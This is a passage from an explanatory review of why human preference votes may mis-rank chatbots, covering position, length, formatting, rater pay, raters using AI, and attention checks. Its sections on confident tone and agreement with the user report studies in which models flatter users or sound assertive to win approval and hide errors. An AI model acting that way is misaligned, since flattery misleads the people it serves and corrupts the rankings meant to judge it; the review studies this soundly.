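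Position bias cancels only if each model appears first as often as second. If one of two equally good models comes first in 60% of their comparisons, it gains 17 points. Katoch and colleagues found a more serious imbalance in MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 had judged. GPT-4 favoured the second answer by 0.165 log-odds, or 29 points, and claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, while llama-13b appeared first far more often than second.

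The evidence on whether human raters favor the first option is mixed. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the share of comparisons that went to the first painting ranged from 52.8% for one expert to 70.0% for another. If position alone caused these figures, being shown first would add 19 rating points to a painting with the first expert and 147 with the second. Position probably wasn't the only cause, because the first painting may also have been the better one more often in some sets of pairs. But experts on the same kind of painting judged identical pairs, so content can't explain the differences within a group.

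Raters of chatbot answers seem less sensitive to position. *Cheems (2025)*, a collection of Chinese comparisons, found no significant preference for either position among its human annotators, although GPT-4o tended to favour the later answer. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes with a winner from Compar:IA, a public site run by the French government. The first answer won 49.94% of them. They link this figure to the dataset's balanced construction, so it may not reliably measure voters' position bias.

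### A shared taste for style

Randomising the order of the answers doesn't remove bias from style, because a model that writes long answers does so on either side of the screen. Suppose raters share a preference for some feature, and it adds 0.25 to an answer's log-odds of winning a vote. If two models are equally good but only one always has that feature, that model wins 56.2% of the votes and leads by 43 Elo points, and collecting more votes doesn't remove the lead.

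The feature's effect on the ranking depends on whether the raters who like it outweigh those who dislike it. If half the raters favour it by 1 log-odds and half dislike it equally strongly, a model with the feature stays level with an equally good rival, and a 191-point lead shrinks to about 154. If 60% favour it and 40% dislike it, the model with the feature gains 32 points over an equally good rival, so its score depends on who happened to vote.

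### A rater's own likings

A preference for one particular model works the same way. Katoch and colleagues estimate that GPT-4, when used as a judge, favours models from its own family by 0.411 log-odds, or 71 points. Human voters have less opportunity to favour a company when the site hides the models' names, but they can still favour a certain kind of answer.

Such likings do cancel when both outputs are of the kind the rater likes. That may explain why Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that votes were more decisive between related models than between unrelated ones, relative to the gap between the models' scores. In 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, excluding ties, votes were 1.37 times as decisive between versions of the same model as between unrelated models, 1.26 times between different sizes within one generation, and 1.12 times between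 other models from the same laboratory. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes, a lead of 105 points, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%, or 73 points.

Related models share a style, so a voter who likes or dislikes that style has no reason to favour one over the other. When the models are unrelated, taste in style affects the vote, and differences in taste between voters pull the result towards 50%. Bakshi and colleagues point out that the votes can't separate this explanation from a simpler one, which is that near-copies differ in only a few details, so a voter may find it easier to see which is better. Limited attention alone would instead make votes between similar models less decisive. Related models did tie more often, in 44% of votes between versions against 35% between unrelated models, but the votes that had a winner were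 more one-sided. Allowing for these effects hardly changed the order of the leaderboard. They matter more to a developer who wants to know by how much a new version beats the old one.

### Length

In Huang and colleagues' first round, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. That figure alone doesn't show that raters prefer length itself, because better models may also write longer answers. To test this, researchers have to change the length of answers and check whether the votes change.

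In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a reply to a brief, under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. In the first study, 51 practising lawyers compared the outputs and picked the one from the higher quality level 66.9% of the time. But the higher-level output was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so the lawyers could have been responding to quality or length.

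Twelve of the lawyers later rejudged 300 of their earlier pairs. Yang and colleagues kept the excellent output the same but regenerated the weaker one to be longer than the excellent output by about as much as it had been shorter. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, a drop of 26.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 41.1). In points, a lead of 150 became a deficit of 44. If being longer helps exactly as much as being shorter hurts, and nothing else changed, length was worth 97 points and everything else that distinguished the excellent output was worth 53.

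That would be a very large effect, but the answers probably changed in other ways too. A model that has to write hundreds more words may add useful analysis, and in legal work a longer answer often covers more of the exceptions. Yang and colleagues therefore describe about two-thirds of the original preference as *associated* with length, not as bias. The estimate is also imprecise, since the share left for other qualities could be from 6 to 57%.

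The size of the difference in length hardly mattered in the original comparisons. The lawyers chose the better output 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest length differences and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest, which suggests that they noticed which output was longer but not by how much. By contrast, the annotators in *Cheems* tended to prefer the longer answer when the difference was moderate and the shorter one when it was too large. On the French site, a difference of one standard deviation in length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers but only 6.3% among longer ones. Language may matter too. In *PRIMEAPE (2026)*, a multilingual set of comparisons, people preferred longer answers most often in Hindi, where they judged the longer one more relevant 85.6% of the time.

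### Formatting

Estimates of the effect of formatting come mostly from adding terms like c(xᵢ − xⱼ) to a Bradley-Terry fit, a method that a later section explains. Huang and colleagues set their own estimates beside those that Arena published in 2024. Converted to points, the advantage of having one standard deviation more of each feature is:

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | Huang and colleagues, round 1 | Huang and colleagues, round 2 |
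|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 43 | 29 | 68 |
| List items | 5 | 51 | 39 |
| Headers | 4 | −1 | 20 |
| Bold text | 3 | 39 | −1 |

The two rounds took place within a few weeks of each other in October 2026, on the same kind of site, yet the estimated effect of bold text fell from 39 points to nothing. Chance explains part of this, since the fits used only 795 and 1,096 votes. Long answers also tend to have more lists, headers and bold text, so a few votes can change how much credit the fit gives to length and to each kind of formatting.

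The French data show the same difficulty with far more votes. Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 27.0% higher odds of winning when it was the only feature in the fit. The figure fell to 19.0% when they included other kinds of formatting, and to 11.0%, or about 18 points, when they also included length and several measures of language. All these estimates control for which model wrote each answer. Varied vocabulary had a larger association, at 16.8% or 27 points, and voters can only notice it by reading, so not every feature associated with winning is one a skimmer would notice.

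### Confident tone and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard (2023)* used hidden instructions to make models write more or less assertively, then had annotators grade the outputs and mark any errors. The annotators gave the least assertive outputs the worst grades. They underestimated the number of factual errors in general, and were less likely to spot them in assertive outputs. The size of the effect may be different in pairwise comparisons of newer models, since the study used grades and models from the Llama 2 generation. But a confident tone hides an error only from someone who doesn't check, and newer models make errors that are harder to find.

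Missing an error resembles inattention, but it favours the model that makes more errors. Suppose two models are equally good except that B makes a factual error in 20% of its answers and A makes none. A rater who caught every error would choose A in all of those cases and half of the rest, giving A 60% of the votes and a lead of 70 Elo points. If raters catch only half the errors, A's share drops to 55% and its lead to 35 points. If B also sounds more confident when it is wrong, raters will miss more of its errors and the lead will shrink further.

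### Agreement with the user

A model can also win approval by telling people they are right, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence (2025)* reports two experiments, one with hypothetical chats and one with live ones. In both, participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than other answers and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions.

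*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compares four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, one told to be mildly sycophantic, one told to be strongly sycophantic, and one given no special instructions. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

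Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with a randomly assigned version. On five-point scales, people rated the accurate version lower than the ordinary one, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one already agreed with users often. In a second study, 198 people used the versions to get feedback on emails, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version gave the feedback.

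These results don't establish that people prefer wrong answers, because the discussions were about opinions and Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on other questions. Their instructions also changed both the model's tone and how often it agreed, so people may have disliked the way it disagreed.

These participants gave ratings instead of choosing between models. A study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying (2026)* is closer to a vote. Its 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. They chose the sycophantic assistant 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance, and the order in which they tried the assistants made no detectable difference.

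A model probably gains more in a ranking by agreeing with the prompt's writer when raters write their own prompts. Voters on a public site ask their own questions and may reveal their opinions in them, so a model can flatter them. Paid raters who judge answers to a stranger's question have less reason to care whether the answers agree with the stranger, though they may still favour answers that match their own views.

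### When a taste is a bias

Whether raters' preference for style counts as an error depends on what the score is meant to measure. If a leaderboard is only meant to show which answers people pick, a preference for bold text is part of what it measures. But someone using it to find the model with the best answers needs to know whether the bold text made the answers better.

Voters sometimes seem to reward formatting because it is useful. When Zilinskas and colleagues split the French votes by task, code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning for programming requests and 6.1% lower odds for writing requests. Bold text was associated with 38.9% higher odds for advice and 34.7% higher odds for summaries, where it helps readers find the main points, but it had no clear benefit in translations. Voters who rewarded formatting out of habit would be expected to reward it in every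 task. The split is rough, though, because simple keyword rules sorted the prompts into tasks.

Splitting the data by conversation length suggests the opposite. Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning in conversations with a single question, but only 3.1% higher odds after two or more. The association for varied vocabulary barely changed. These results are consistent with bold text mainly swaying people who look at the answers briefly. However, users choose whether to continue, so the people and questions in the two groups may differ in other ways.

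Zilinskas and colleagues also compared the rankings with benchmarks that don't depend on votes. Removing the effect of formatting did not bring the ranking closer to these benchmarks, which it should have done if raters' taste for formatting were purely a bias. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability, was 0.717 for the raw ranking and 0.703 after the adjustment. The adjusted ranking also matched the six other benchmarks slightly less well, although every difference was within the margin of error. This is only weak evidence that formatting makes answers better, because the developers with the resources to build strong models may also train them most heavily on human preferences. Ability and formatting would then go together even if the formatting were useless to readers.

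Another way to tell an error from a real preference is to ask whether the rater would keep her vote if she had more time or knew more. She would change a vote for an answer with an error she missed, since she presumably wanted a correct answer, but she might keep a vote for a longer answer if she read the extra paragraphs and learned something from them.

Raters' preference for agreement is the hardest case. People who chose the sycophantic assistant tended to report that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to report that it gave the most useful advice. Many of them therefore seem to have known what they were choosing, and for someone who wants company, that is a real preference. Yet the same work links sycophantic AI to finding conversations with other people more effortful and less satisfying over time, which nobody could take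 into account after a few minutes. Those votes would also be a poor guide for a reader who uses the ranking to find a model that will criticise her business plan, even if every voter was sincere.

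## How pay and working conditions affect raters' judgments

A paid rater can read both answers and check their facts, or she can glance at them and click. Being careful takes more effort, but the company gets a vote either way and can't directly see how careful she was. Economists call this kind of problem moral hazard, and Liu and colleagues apply the idea to preference data. A rater's care therefore depends partly on what the job rewards. Most experiments on this question used other online tasks, such as proofreading, so their results apply to comparisons of chatbot answers only by inference.

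### Pay per item and pay per hour

Suppose a vendor pays $1 per comparison. A rater who spends five minutes on each comparison earns $12 an hour, and one who spends one minute earns $60, as long as nobody rejects her work. An hourly wage removes this reward for speed, but the vendor then also pays for slow work and idle time.

Piece rates can also reward volume unevenly. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual set of test questions, offered contributors $0.50 to $0.70 for each question and answer, with higher rates for larger deliveries. Before bonuses, 500 pairs earned $250, but one more pair moved the whole delivery to the next rate and raised the total to about $301. Beyond 2,000 pairs, each additional thousand earned only $50. The formula included bonuses for formatting work and for covering several subjects, but no term for accuracy. These contributors wrote questions and didn't rank answers,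 but a vendor could pay for comparisons the same way.

Piece rates can work well when someone notices bad work. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) describe how Safelite, a company that fits car windscreens, became 44% more productive after switching from hourly wages to piece rates, under a policy that discouraged careless work. Piece rates may work less well for raters, because a careless vote is harder to notice than a badly fitted windscreen.

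Mao and colleagues tested three ways of paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. The task came from Planet Hunters, a project whose volunteers look for planets around other stars. A planet passing in front of its star dims it slightly, and the workers had to mark these dips on graphs of the star's brightness. Some graphs contained artificial dips, so the researchers could check the workers' marks against known answers. They randomly assigned 356 workers to one of the three schemes, none of which tied pay to accuracy, and chose rates that they expected to produce similar hourly earnings.

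| Pay | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Marks that were correct | Dips found | Cost per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.31 cents per graph | 21 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% | 3.3 cents |
| 1.97 cents per mark | 28 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% | 3.7 cents |
| 8 cents per minute | 35 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 4.6 cents |
| Unpaid volunteers | about 50 | 1.25 | 65.6% | 51.8% | none |

Workers paid by the minute spent 62% longer on each graph than those paid by the graph. They were more accurate, but each graph cost about 40% more. Workers paid by the mark made the most marks and got the highest share of them wrong. The pay scheme affected speed far more than accuracy, so a buyer might reasonably prefer to pay by the graph and have more people look at each one.

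When people were asked to mark dips in graphs, workers paid per graph found far fewer dips in the hardest graphs than volunteers or workers paid per mark did. If raters behave similarly, pay per comparison reduces attention most for long or technical answers, which can change how the models rank.

The volunteers did about as well as the paid workers overall, and their accuracy fell less as the graphs got harder. But the volunteers used a different interface, which sometimes asked additional questions, and they included dedicated amateur astronomers. A voter who visits a chatbot site for help with an email may be much less careful, so the result is weak evidence about public leaderboards.

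Workers aren't always paid the advertised rate for every hour they work. Reboot's *Training LLMs On My Loved Ones' Data* describes a platform that advertised $50 an hour to mathematicians for writing difficult prompts and correcting a model's reasoning. Half of the assigned tasks were reviews of other people's prompts, which paid $25 an hour. If the model answered a question correctly too quickly, the writer earned nothing for the time she had spent on it. A rule like that also affects the data, because it gives people a financial incentive to find prompts on which this particular model fails.

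### A year of hourly and per-conversation work at IBM

*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compares two pay arrangements in AI data work. For about a year, IBM had two groups create conversations with a chatbot that answers from a collection of documents. The annotators wrote the questions, checked the passages the chatbot retrieved and corrected its answers. Seven internal annotators earned an hourly wage. Forty external annotators, recruited by an outside company, earned a fee for each accepted conversation, with no extra pay for redoing a rejected one.

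The internal annotators took an average of 60 to 75 minutes per conversation, and the external annotators took 30 to 45. At the final review, 87% of the internal annotators' conversations passed, compared with 69% of the external annotators'. Before that review, the external annotators' company had rejected 309 of their 800 conversations.

Other explanations fit these figures at least as well as the idea that piece pay produced hasty work. The internal conversations averaged 7.6 questions and the external ones 4.2, so both groups spent roughly seven to eleven minutes per question. The fee may have encouraged people to write shorter conversations without making them rush each question. In a pilot, the external conversations were slightly longer than the internal ones, at 4.0 questions against 3.7. The groups diverged after the researchers gave them feedback, which the internal annotators received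 in meetings and direct messages and the external ones through an intermediary. If the pay arrangements were the same in the pilot, this suggests that the feedback mattered more than the pay.

The groups also differed in experience. Most of the internal annotators had at least five years, while most of the external annotators who answered a survey had less than three. The internal annotators also did the reviewing, so they were judging their own group's work against the other group's. Rosenthal and colleagues present the study mainly as a comparison of feedback arrangements and acknowledge that it was not a controlled experiment. The study's task was also much more demanding than choosing between two finished answers.

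### Whether higher pay improves the work

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tested pay levels by having 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers proofread articles of 500 to 700 words, each with 20 added spelling mistakes. The task offered everyone basic pay of $0.50. After accepting it, some workers learned that they would get another $1 whatever they did, and others that they would get the $1 only if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. The rest heard nothing about a bonus. Half of the workers in each group also learned that finding a single mistake would guarantee their basic pay.

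Among workers without that guarantee, the unconditional dollar and the conditional dollar each raised the average number of mistakes found by 1.3, so tripling the pay had a fairly small effect. The conditional bonus cost less because not everyone earned it.

The guarantee had an effect of similar size in the other direction. Workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes when they knew that finding one would guarantee their pay. Ho and colleagues infer that workers ordinarily try harder because they fear rejection, even when nobody has stated a standard. Mao and colleagues found signs of the same fear in their study, where many workers stopped early because they doubted the quality of their work. On Mechanical Turk, a rejected task earns nothing and lowers the worker's approval rating, which can exclude her from other jobs.

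Several earlier studies had found that higher pay led people to do more tasks but not better work. Ho and colleagues suggest that the tasks were too easy or that the effort expected was already clear from the instructions. They also argue that results on bonuses depend on the amounts. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, found that the size of a bonus alone made no difference, but their smallest bonus was already four times the basic pay. When the bonus rose between two similar tasks, workers did better on the second, and when it fell they did worse. Vendors who cut rates during a project could likewise make raters less attentive, and a strong model that raters first saw after the cut would then appear to have a smaller lead than it would have had before.

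Extra pay helps only when extra effort improves the result. Across four tasks, Ho and colleagues found that workers who spent more time did better work on the tasks where bonuses helped, but not on the others. Comparing chatbot answers probably involves both kinds of task. More time helps a rater find false claims, but it may not change which tone she prefers. A vendor could test this by checking, separately for factual questions and matters of taste, whether raters who spend longer on a comparison agree with experts more often.

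### Penalties for disagreement

Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared fourteen incentive schemes on about 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers. Only two clearly made answers more accurate, and both tied a worker's pay to her peers' responses. One reduced workers' pay when their answers disagreed with those of others, and the other used Bayesian Truth Serum, a payment method that the next section explains. Direct rewards for correct answers had little effect, though Ho and colleagues point out that the bonus was only 3 cents on a base payment of 30 cents.

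The task in that experiment had known answers, so a worker who disagreed with most of the others was probably wrong. With preferences, a rater may disagree because she sincerely likes the less popular answer, and a penalty for disagreeing gives her a reason to hide her preference. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one answer, and 30% of the remaining raters switch to it to protect their pay. The observed share rises to 72%, and a 70-point Elo lead grows to 164 points. Guessing the majority view therefore widens the gaps between models, whereas random clicking shrinks them. Such guessing also makes raters agree more, which a vendor could mistake for better work.

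Guessing what other raters will choose distorts rankings more when the guesses are wrong. A rater who expects others to favour the longer answer may choose it even though she prefers the shorter one. If enough raters do this, the longer answer can win a majority even though most raters don't prefer it.

A reviewer with the power to reject votes creates a similar incentive, except that the rater has to guess what one person thinks. Vague standards make the problem worse. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States, lists unclear evaluation metrics among their problems, along with low wages, unpaid training and time pressure. Neither Shaw's experiment nor this report measures how often raters of chatbot answers change their votes to satisfy a reviewer.

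### Deadlines and unfamiliar subjects

*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces a Guardian report on people who rate and moderate the output of Google's AI products, including its chatbot Gemini. Thousands of them work through GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. One worker had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, and said the pressure had led to anxiety and panic attacks. The Guardian interviewed ten current and former employees, too few to show how common such experiences were.

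A ten-minute limit is long enough for many comparisons, since the Berkeley students who rechecked Chatbot Arena votes needed at most five minutes. But just reading two 1,500-word answers at 240 words a minute takes more than twelve minutes, so the limit forces raters to skim the longest pairs, even if they are paid by the hour and have no other reason to hurry.

A rule against skipping unfamiliar subjects can also distort rankings. Suppose two models are equally good on four-fifths of prompts, but the rest need specialist knowledge, and specialists would prefer model A on 80% of those. If specialists judge these prompts, A leads by 42 Elo points overall. If raters who don't know the subject vote at random on them, the lead disappears. If those raters choose B 60% of the time because it sounds more confident, B leads by 14 points.

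Letting raters skip prompts solves this only if someone better qualified rates the skipped prompts. Otherwise the specialist prompts drop out of the data, and the two models in this example tie again. The ranking would then be accurate for everyday questions but misleading for specialists.

Poor working conditions can also stop a vendor from learning about such problems, because raters who fear for their jobs are unlikely to report that a deadline is impossible or an instruction makes no sense. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, cites media reports from September 2025 that GlobalLogic workers lost their jobs after raising concerns about pay and conditions. In January 2026, workers went on strike at the Dublin offices of Covalen, whose services for Meta include AI training. The IBM researchers learned about faults in their instructions from the internal annotators, whom they could talk to,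 but never received comments on the training materials from the external group, which was having many of the same difficulties.

Vendors emphasise annotators' education and the flexibility of the work. A report by Oxford Economics (2025), which Scale AI hosts on its website, found that 84% of the annotators surveyed had at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the US workforce. It presents annotation as work that fits around other commitments, and 94% of respondents had other professional or academic activities. By contrast, AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that outsourcing companies face accusations of underpayment and wage theft. Both accounts could be true. An educated person may value flexible hours and still get too little time for each task, and a degree doesn't help much with prompts outside its subject.

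### Raters who let someone else, or an AI, decide

The person who casts a vote may not be the person the vendor approved. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, a reporter joined a WhatsApp group whose organiser, using a Kenyan phone number, claimed to have "verified Outlier accounts" based in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. Outlier is Scale AI's annotation platform. Someone who buys such an account may lack the expertise or local knowledge for which the vendor selected the original owner. The vendor's records would also be wrong about where its raters live, which matters if an analyst uses those records to make the sample representative.

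Other raters have used chatbots to do their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors helping to improve OpenAI's models had been fired for this. Their work was fairly close to preference ranking, since they assessed users' prompts and chatbots' responses, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… slop to it*. Internal rules prohibit ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and AI detectors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). Tech Times' *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that the agencies manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit them for AI use.

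The firings prove that some raters do this, but not how many. Benja (2026), in *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI*, summarises a New Scientist investigation that found the practice among many people paid to train advanced models. A figure is available only for other online work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a survey in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies, admitted using language models to answer open-ended questions. Blocking copy and paste or showing the questions as images reduces such use but doesn't end it.

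The share of raters who use a chatbot could be quite different for comparisons. Pasting two answers into a chatbot takes longer than clicking on one of them, so a rater who only wants to finish quickly has little reason to use one. A chatbot saves her more time if the vendor also wants a written explanation of each choice, or if the answers are long and technical.

Even a rater who makes the final decision herself may follow an AI's suggestion. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 people made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective questions, some with suggested answers from a language model. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident and moved their answers towards the model's. AI models also appeared much more accurate when measured against these influenced labels than against labels from people working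 alone. Participants were labelling rather than comparing outputs, and the researchers supplied the suggestions openly, so the effect may be larger or smaller for raters who secretly consult a chatbot about a comparison.

AI-written votes bring the AI's own biases into a ranking. Katoch and colleagues estimated that GPT-4, as a judge, favoured models from its own family by 71 points. If a judge with that bias cast a fifth of the votes, a model from its family would gain about 14 points over an equally good rival from another family. Raters who consult the same chatbot will also tend to agree with one another, so a vendor that pays for agreement could end up rewarding them.

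### Strain as a possible source of bias

Long hours and distressing material might also change which answers raters prefer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation. If many raters work under the same conditions, their votes could shift in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a plan for testing this hypothesis but have no direct evidence that the change has happened in preference raters.

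They describe two ways it could happen. Raters might carry strain over from other jobs for the same vendor, such as labelling violent or abusive content, or they might meet distressing prompts about self-harm or abuse while comparing answers. If strain affects a fraction f of the votes and changes the chance of choosing an answer by δ, the observed chance is

p = p₀ + fδ

where p₀ is the chance without strain. In one of their examples, strain affects 20% of votes and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the sympathetic answer. Two otherwise equal answers would then split the votes 53 to 47, a lead of 21 points. Both inputs are invented for illustration.

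Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same group, their votes would give about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured that correlation among preference raters.

The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. Even if preference raters experience it too, it could affect their votes differently than Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict. For example, an exhausted rater might lose patience with long, sympathetic answers and choose shorter ones.

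The proposed pilot study would give 200 prompts to three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, and check whether measures of sympathy and validation are reliable and whether they are higher for prompts about distress. Even a strong result would reveal little about tired human raters, because GPT-4o supplied the ratings for the new comparisons used to train that model.

Testing the hypothesis requires vendors' records of who judged what, when, and after seeing which material. The hypothesis would lose support if raters' preferences stayed stable over time after controlling for changes in topics, models and instructions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also suggest comparing raters' choices under neutral and deliberately stressful conditions. That study would need ethical review because it could harm participants.

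## Checking raters and paying them for careful judgments

To reward careful raters, a vendor first has to identify them. It can't simply mark votes right or wrong, because a careful rater may sincerely prefer the less popular answer. It also can't judge raters by the quality of the model that a developer later trains on their votes. Liu and colleagues point out that developers pool votes from many raters and often add AI-generated data, so nobody can trace a good or bad model back to one person.

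Vendors therefore use indirect checks, such as comparing a rater's choices with an expert's, showing her the same comparison twice, or mixing in golden questions, which have known answers. For each kind of check, the share she passes rises with her attention rate. The vendor needs fewer checks when that share rises more steeply.

### Agreement with an expert

A common check is to have a manager or senior rater judge a sample of the same comparisons and count how often the two agree. Suppose a share p of careful raters would prefer the first answer, and the expert would pick it with probability q. A rater who flips a coin agrees with the expert half the time by luck. Across many comparisons, the expected rate of agreement is

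(1 + c·a) / 2

where a is the attention rate and c is the average of 4(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2). The value of c is 1 when careful raters and the expert would all pick the same answer every time, and 0 when the comparisons are toss-ups.

If p and q are both 75%, c is 0.25. A fully attentive rater then agrees with the expert 62.5% of the time, and a rater who guesses on a fifth of her comparisons agrees 60% of the time. Telling these two raters apart, with a 10% chance of mistaking either one for the other, would take about 2,500 comparisons.

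Liu and colleagues calculated how well this kind of check could work at best on four preference datasets. They mostly used reward models to estimate how careful raters would split on each pair, and they assumed a checker who knew those splits exactly. Even with that knowledge, the checker needed about 100 to 500 comparisons to judge one rater reasonably reliably on three of the datasets. The fourth needed far fewer, because one answer was clearly better in most of its pairs. A vendor whose raters each judge 1,000 pairs a week would have to recheck a few hundred of each rater's pairs. It could hire the experts to do the original work instead, but their judgments would also need checking.

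Under this check, a careful rater with unusual taste can also look careless. If she picks the first answer 25% of the time in comparisons where the expert picks it 75% of the time, and their choices are independent, the two agree in 37.5% of cases. Someone who flips a coin agrees with the expert in 50%. If her pay depended on agreement, she would earn more by flipping a coin than by judging carefully.

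### The same comparison twice

To get around differences in taste, Liu and colleagues suggest comparing each rater with herself. The vendor puts some comparisons into her work twice and counts how often she gives the same answer. The expected rate is

1/2 + a(1 − d)/2

where d allows for honest changes of mind, so that a careful rater reverses her earlier choice with probability d/2. If d is 0.1, a fully attentive rater repeats her choice 95% of the time, and one with an attention rate of 0.8 repeats it 86% of the time. About 65 repeated comparisons would separate them as reliably as the 2,500 expert checks. If the rater's attention varies independently between the two showings, a² replaces a in the formula. The less attentive rater's rate then falls to 79%, which makes her even easier to spot.

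These figures depend on d being small. Thurstone built his scale on the observation that a judge's choice between the same two things can change from one occasion to the next. When raters split 75–25 between two answers, it may be that three-quarters of them firmly prefer one and the rest firmly prefer the other. Careful raters will then repeat their choices, and the check works well. But if every rater wavers, picking the favourite three times out of four, even a careful rater repeats her choice only 62.5% of the time, and the check is no better than comparing her with an expert. Real comparisons probably involve some of each, so a vendor would do well to measure d first on raters it already trusts.

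A rater can also pass this check without reading anything. One who always picks the first answer will be perfectly consistent unless the vendor swaps the order for the second showing, in which case she fails every time. Swapping doesn't catch a rater who always picks the longer answer, because she repeats her choice 100% of the time, compared with 95% for the careful rater. Tying pay to consistency gives raters a reason to adopt such a rule, and their votes then add to the style effect. Checking for raters who almost always pick the longer answer would catch the most obvious cases.

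### Golden questions

A golden question has a near-certain answer, so c is close to 1 and a rater with attention rate a answers correctly with a probability of about (1 + a)/2. A rater with an attention rate of 0.8 gets 90% of golden questions right and has only about a 10% chance of answering 22 in a row correctly, while a fully attentive rater should make almost no mistakes.

The difficulty is finding questions with near-certain answers among comparisons that are mostly matters of preference. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, do this with a reward model. For each pair waiting for judgment, the reward model predicts the probability p̂ that people prefer the first answer, and its certainty is

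2 · |p̂ − 1/2|

The vendor uses the pairs with the highest reward-model certainty as check questions, and human experts can then remove any that look doubtful. On most of the six preference datasets that Liu, Cai and colleagues tried, the reward model matched the recorded preference for over 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by certainty. Because the check questions come from the ordinary work, raters can't easily recognise them and be careful only on those. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred questions, because raters can more easily exploit a small set.

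They tested the method on 90 raters recruited through Prolific. Each rater saw nine pairs of answers to prompts that were mostly about harmful or illegal acts, and picked the safer answer in each. Two of the pairs were checks. Half the raters saw these as ordinary-looking golden questions, while the other half saw them with an added instruction to select a particular answer, a common kind of attention check in surveys. All raters knew that the task contained a check and that passing it earned a bonus worth half the base pay. The table shows how accurately raters judged the other seven pairs.

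| Type of check | Raters who passed | Raters who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Golden questions separated the better raters from the worse ones more clearly, but the evidence is weak. With 45 raters per group and seven pairs each, chance could easily produce a four-point difference between the gaps. Two questions are also a poor filter, since a rater who guesses at random passes a quarter of the time and one with an attention rate of 0.8 passes 81%. Because every rater faced a check and a bonus, the experiment can't show whether golden questions make people more careful.

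The bigger risk is that golden questions reward agreement with the reward model that selected them. If the model has learned to favour long answers, its confidence will tend to be highest on pairs where it scores the longer answer higher. A rater can then pass by always picking the longer answer, and can lose her bonus for noticing a mistake in it. The experiment would not have revealed this, because a reward model's confidence was also above 90% on the seven ordinary pairs. A vendor can reduce the risk by making the shorter answer correct in half of the golden questions and by asking experts to judge them without seeing the model's prediction.

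Golden questions are also easy by design. A rater may pass them by reading just closely enough to notice that one answer is plainly worse, and still miss a factual error when both answers look good. Passing is therefore better evidence that she notices obvious differences than that she reads carefully in the close comparisons that decide the order of the leading models.

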